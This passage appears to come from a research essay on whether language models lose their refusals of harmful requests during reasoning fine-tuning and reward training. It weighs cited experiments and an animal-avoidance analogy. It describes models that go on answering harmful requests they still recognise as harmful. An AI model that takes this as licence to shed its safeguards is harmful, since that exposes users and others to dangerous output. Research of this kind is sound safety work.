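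Developers often teach a model to reason with demonstrations before they use reward. If the model lost its refusals at that stage, researchers who compared the final model with the original chat model would wrongly attribute the loss to reward training. To isolate its effect, they would need to test the same model immediately before and after reward training, with long reasoning switched on both times.

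In the case that Yong and Bach tested, a small amount of safety data prevented the loss of refusals. Adding 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the training of s1.1-7B produced a model that refused more than 95% of harmful requests and still reasoned well.

### Avoidance or absence of pressure

A chat model probably keeps most of its refusals when it trains on its own answers to harmless tasks and continues to answer in its usual way. The evidence is mostly indirect, because the experiments with the best-matched gains did not test refusals and the chat models with separate safety scores had learned little mathematics.

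When refusals survive training on unrelated tasks, this isn't much like the persistence of avoidance. A dog that jumps at every buzzer never finds out that the shock has been turned off, so jumping protects the habit from correction. Refusing can't protect itself this way during training on mathematics, because the model refuses nothing. The model is more like a dog that spends a month away from the shuttle box, learning to fetch, and jumps at the first buzzer when it returns, which we would say shows that it remembered.

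The sampling bottleneck and the KL explanation also make different predictions. If refusals persist because the model rarely samples compliance, it should keep refusing a request it answers once in 10,000 tries much longer than one it answers once in five. If they persist because the model stays near its starting point, both rates should stay roughly the same, and a model that often complies should keep doing so. Cho and colleagues' results fit the second prediction better. After reward training, the 7B base model gave harmful answers about as often as before, and the 7B chat model still mostly withheld them.

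SFT on unrelated tasks damages much more than refusals, so the loss of refusals after such training does not by itself show that avoidance is especially fragile. A defender of the fine-tuning argument could point out that refusals faded after training on Alpaca even though it contains no harmful answers for the model to copy. But SFT can also damage conversational ability, which is not a form of avoidance. After SFT on arithmetic puzzles, Chen and colleagues' larger Llama model fell from a 41.6% win rate in a test of general conversation to 0%, whereas after GRPO it scored 42.0%.

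Evidence that refusals are especially fragile would have to show them fading while other things the model had learned stayed intact. The reasoning models come closest to this, since they still recognised nearly all the harmful requests they went on to answer. This is some evidence that models lose refusals more easily than the ability to recognise harmful requests, but it doesn't show that penalties are the reason.
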